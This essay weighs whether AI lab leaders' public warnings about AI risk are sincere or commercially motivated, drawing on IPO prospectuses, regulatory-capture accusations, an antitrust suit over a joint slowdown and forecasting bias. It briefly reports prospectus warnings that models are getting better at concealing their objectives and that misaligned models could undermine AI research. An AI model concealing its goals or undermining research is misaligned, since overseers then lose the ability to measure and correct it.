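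OpenAI's IPO delay is another case where safety concerns and financial interests favored the same decision. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported on 13 September that the company was putting safety first. But Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) had reported in June that Altman was considering a delay to get a $1 trillion valuation. By December, OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says investor interest had fallen short. Altman may have been sincere about safety, but given the June report, the postponement can't be used as evidence that he was.

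### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains many of the same warnings as Amodei's essays. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Length is a poor guide to how alarmed a company is, though, since Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words.

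| Subject | In the prospectus | In Amodei's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI capability may advance faster than safety measures | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet |
| Extinction | AI could pose an existential risk | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| AI doing AI research | A competitive advantage, but misaligned models could undermine the work | Dangerous enough to need a legal speed limit |

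Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the first forecast comes from September. The main difference is that Amodei gives dates and probabilities in public, while the lawyers wrote "could" and "may". A warning without a date or a probability protects a company from lawsuits and can hardly turn out false.

The prospectus is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invents dangers to impress the public while telling investors a different story. According to Nolan, for instance, Anthropic warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. But commercial motives seem to have affected what the company emphasized. Mowshowitz thought it was trying to sound as normal as possible and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

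The prospectus also shows how belief and commercial interest can reinforce each other. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, about 11 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Only people who expected AI to become much more valuable would sign such contracts, so the contracts are evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But now that they have signed, they need investors and customers to share that expectation.

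Reuters reports that Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days partly because of investor pressure. But investors can't simply vote the founders out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest can choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The founders therefore have more freedom to slow down than most chief executives, though they will need to raise more money to pay for computing.

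### Accusations of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means companies get rules that serve them instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals. Anthropic denies this. LeCun made a similar charge against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023. In January 2026, Huang said chief executives who ask for regulation have conflicting interests. Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

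Amodei's November proposals fit this theory only partly. A lab that wanted to keep out small competitors would ask for expensive rules that apply to everybody, but Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wanted states to be free to add stricter rules and didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, which are odd requests from someone seeking a light national standard.

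Anthropic would still benefit. It had already worked with outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would be less of a burden to it than to its rivals. Tighter controls on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei also has security reasons for wanting those controls, so we can't tell from his request whether his motive is security or commercial gain.

### The antitrust suit

Four subscribers to AI services made a different version of the charge in a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) says they accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it.

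The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself.

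The lawsuit suggests a commercial motive that the other critics tend to overlook. In a race, each company has to spend heavily to keep its place, so all of them could save money by slowing down together, even if none believed in the danger. Anthropic would save less than this suggests, because it would still owe many of its computing payments. Three public endorsements of an essay are also weak evidence of a deal, particularly since the companies hadn't agreed on a speed.

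The plaintiffs don't argue that the danger is invented, either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked for a narrow government waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. By openly supporting a joint slowdown, both men exposed their companies to a suit like this one, at a small but real cost.

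### Evidence that they mean it

OpenAI's founders wrote about the same fears in private emails years before the company had a product to sell. This rules out the theory that the industry made up the danger once it had shares to promote. Self-interest is still possible, because the founders were already competing for donations and recruits.

This early belief is less helpful for judging whether the leaders are right. People who think AI will transform the world within their lifetime are much more likely than others to found an AI lab. Even if only one person in a hundred held that view, nearly all lab leaders could hold it. Their agreement would then reflect who chooses to lead AI labs, and would add little independent evidence about takeoff.

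Support from people outside the companies is better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have no AI lab's sales to protect, also warn of an intelligence explosion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and spoke at the November protest. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic beyond free use of Claude. These outsiders have their own interests, since alarm about AI brings attention to researchers and work to evaluators, and many belong to the same intellectual circle as the founders. But former employees who stand outside Anthropic's offices asking for a ban on recursive self-improvement can't be doing so to sell its shares.

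The labs' actions are harder to interpret. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier, alongside Amodei's calls to slow down. This behavior fits both a cynic and a sincere person who feared that stopping alone would give the lead to somebody worse. OpenAI's September pause is more informative because the company stopped before its rivals did, though it was reacting to an accident and would have been embarrassed to carry on.

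### The sceptics' interests

Huang's company sells AI chips, and a slowdown could leave many of them unsold. In September he said that AGI had arrived, and he also opposed the slowdown that other leaders supported. The best message for a seller of AI hardware is that AI is powerful enough to be worth buying but safe enough that it doesn't need to be slowed down. Huang's statements fit that message more closely than Amodei's do. Zuckerberg's also come close, since he has promised superintelligence and argued that competition will keep it safe.

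LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors decide that those models are a dead end. But he was already making that argument when he worked for Meta, which was investing heavily in them. This is the same kind of evidence as the early OpenAI emails, and it suggests that his belief came before his financial interest.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, from Andrew Ng's teaching company, called fears about AI "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving" and urged developers to improve the technology as fast as possible. A company that teaches people to build AI also benefits from that advice. Microsoft fits the pattern less well. It sells cloud computing for AI, yet Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing.

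None of this refutes the sceptics' arguments, because who sells chips has no bearing on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one harder. There are also commercial interests on both sides of the question. The same newsletter cites the analyst Michael Spencer's observation that the latest very large seed rounds, the first major investments in new companies, went to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement.

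### Has anyone measured the bias?

In 2015, AI Impacts compared published forecasts and found that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because financial interest distorted forecasts or because optimists chose to work on AGI, and the comparison can't show which. It also concerns timelines, so it provides little evidence about takeoff speed.

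The comparison is cleaner in finance, because many analysts forecast the results of the same company and only some work for banks that sell its shares. In 1998 the accounting researchers Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found that analysts at those banks gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than independent analysts. Their forecasts of near-term earnings, which investors could soon check, were generally no higher.

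If AI leaders behave similarly, their interests should distort vague claims about the distant future more than figures checkable within months. For example, an auditor could check Anthropic's claim about how much of its code Claude writes, but not Altman's claim that the world is on the eve of the singularity.
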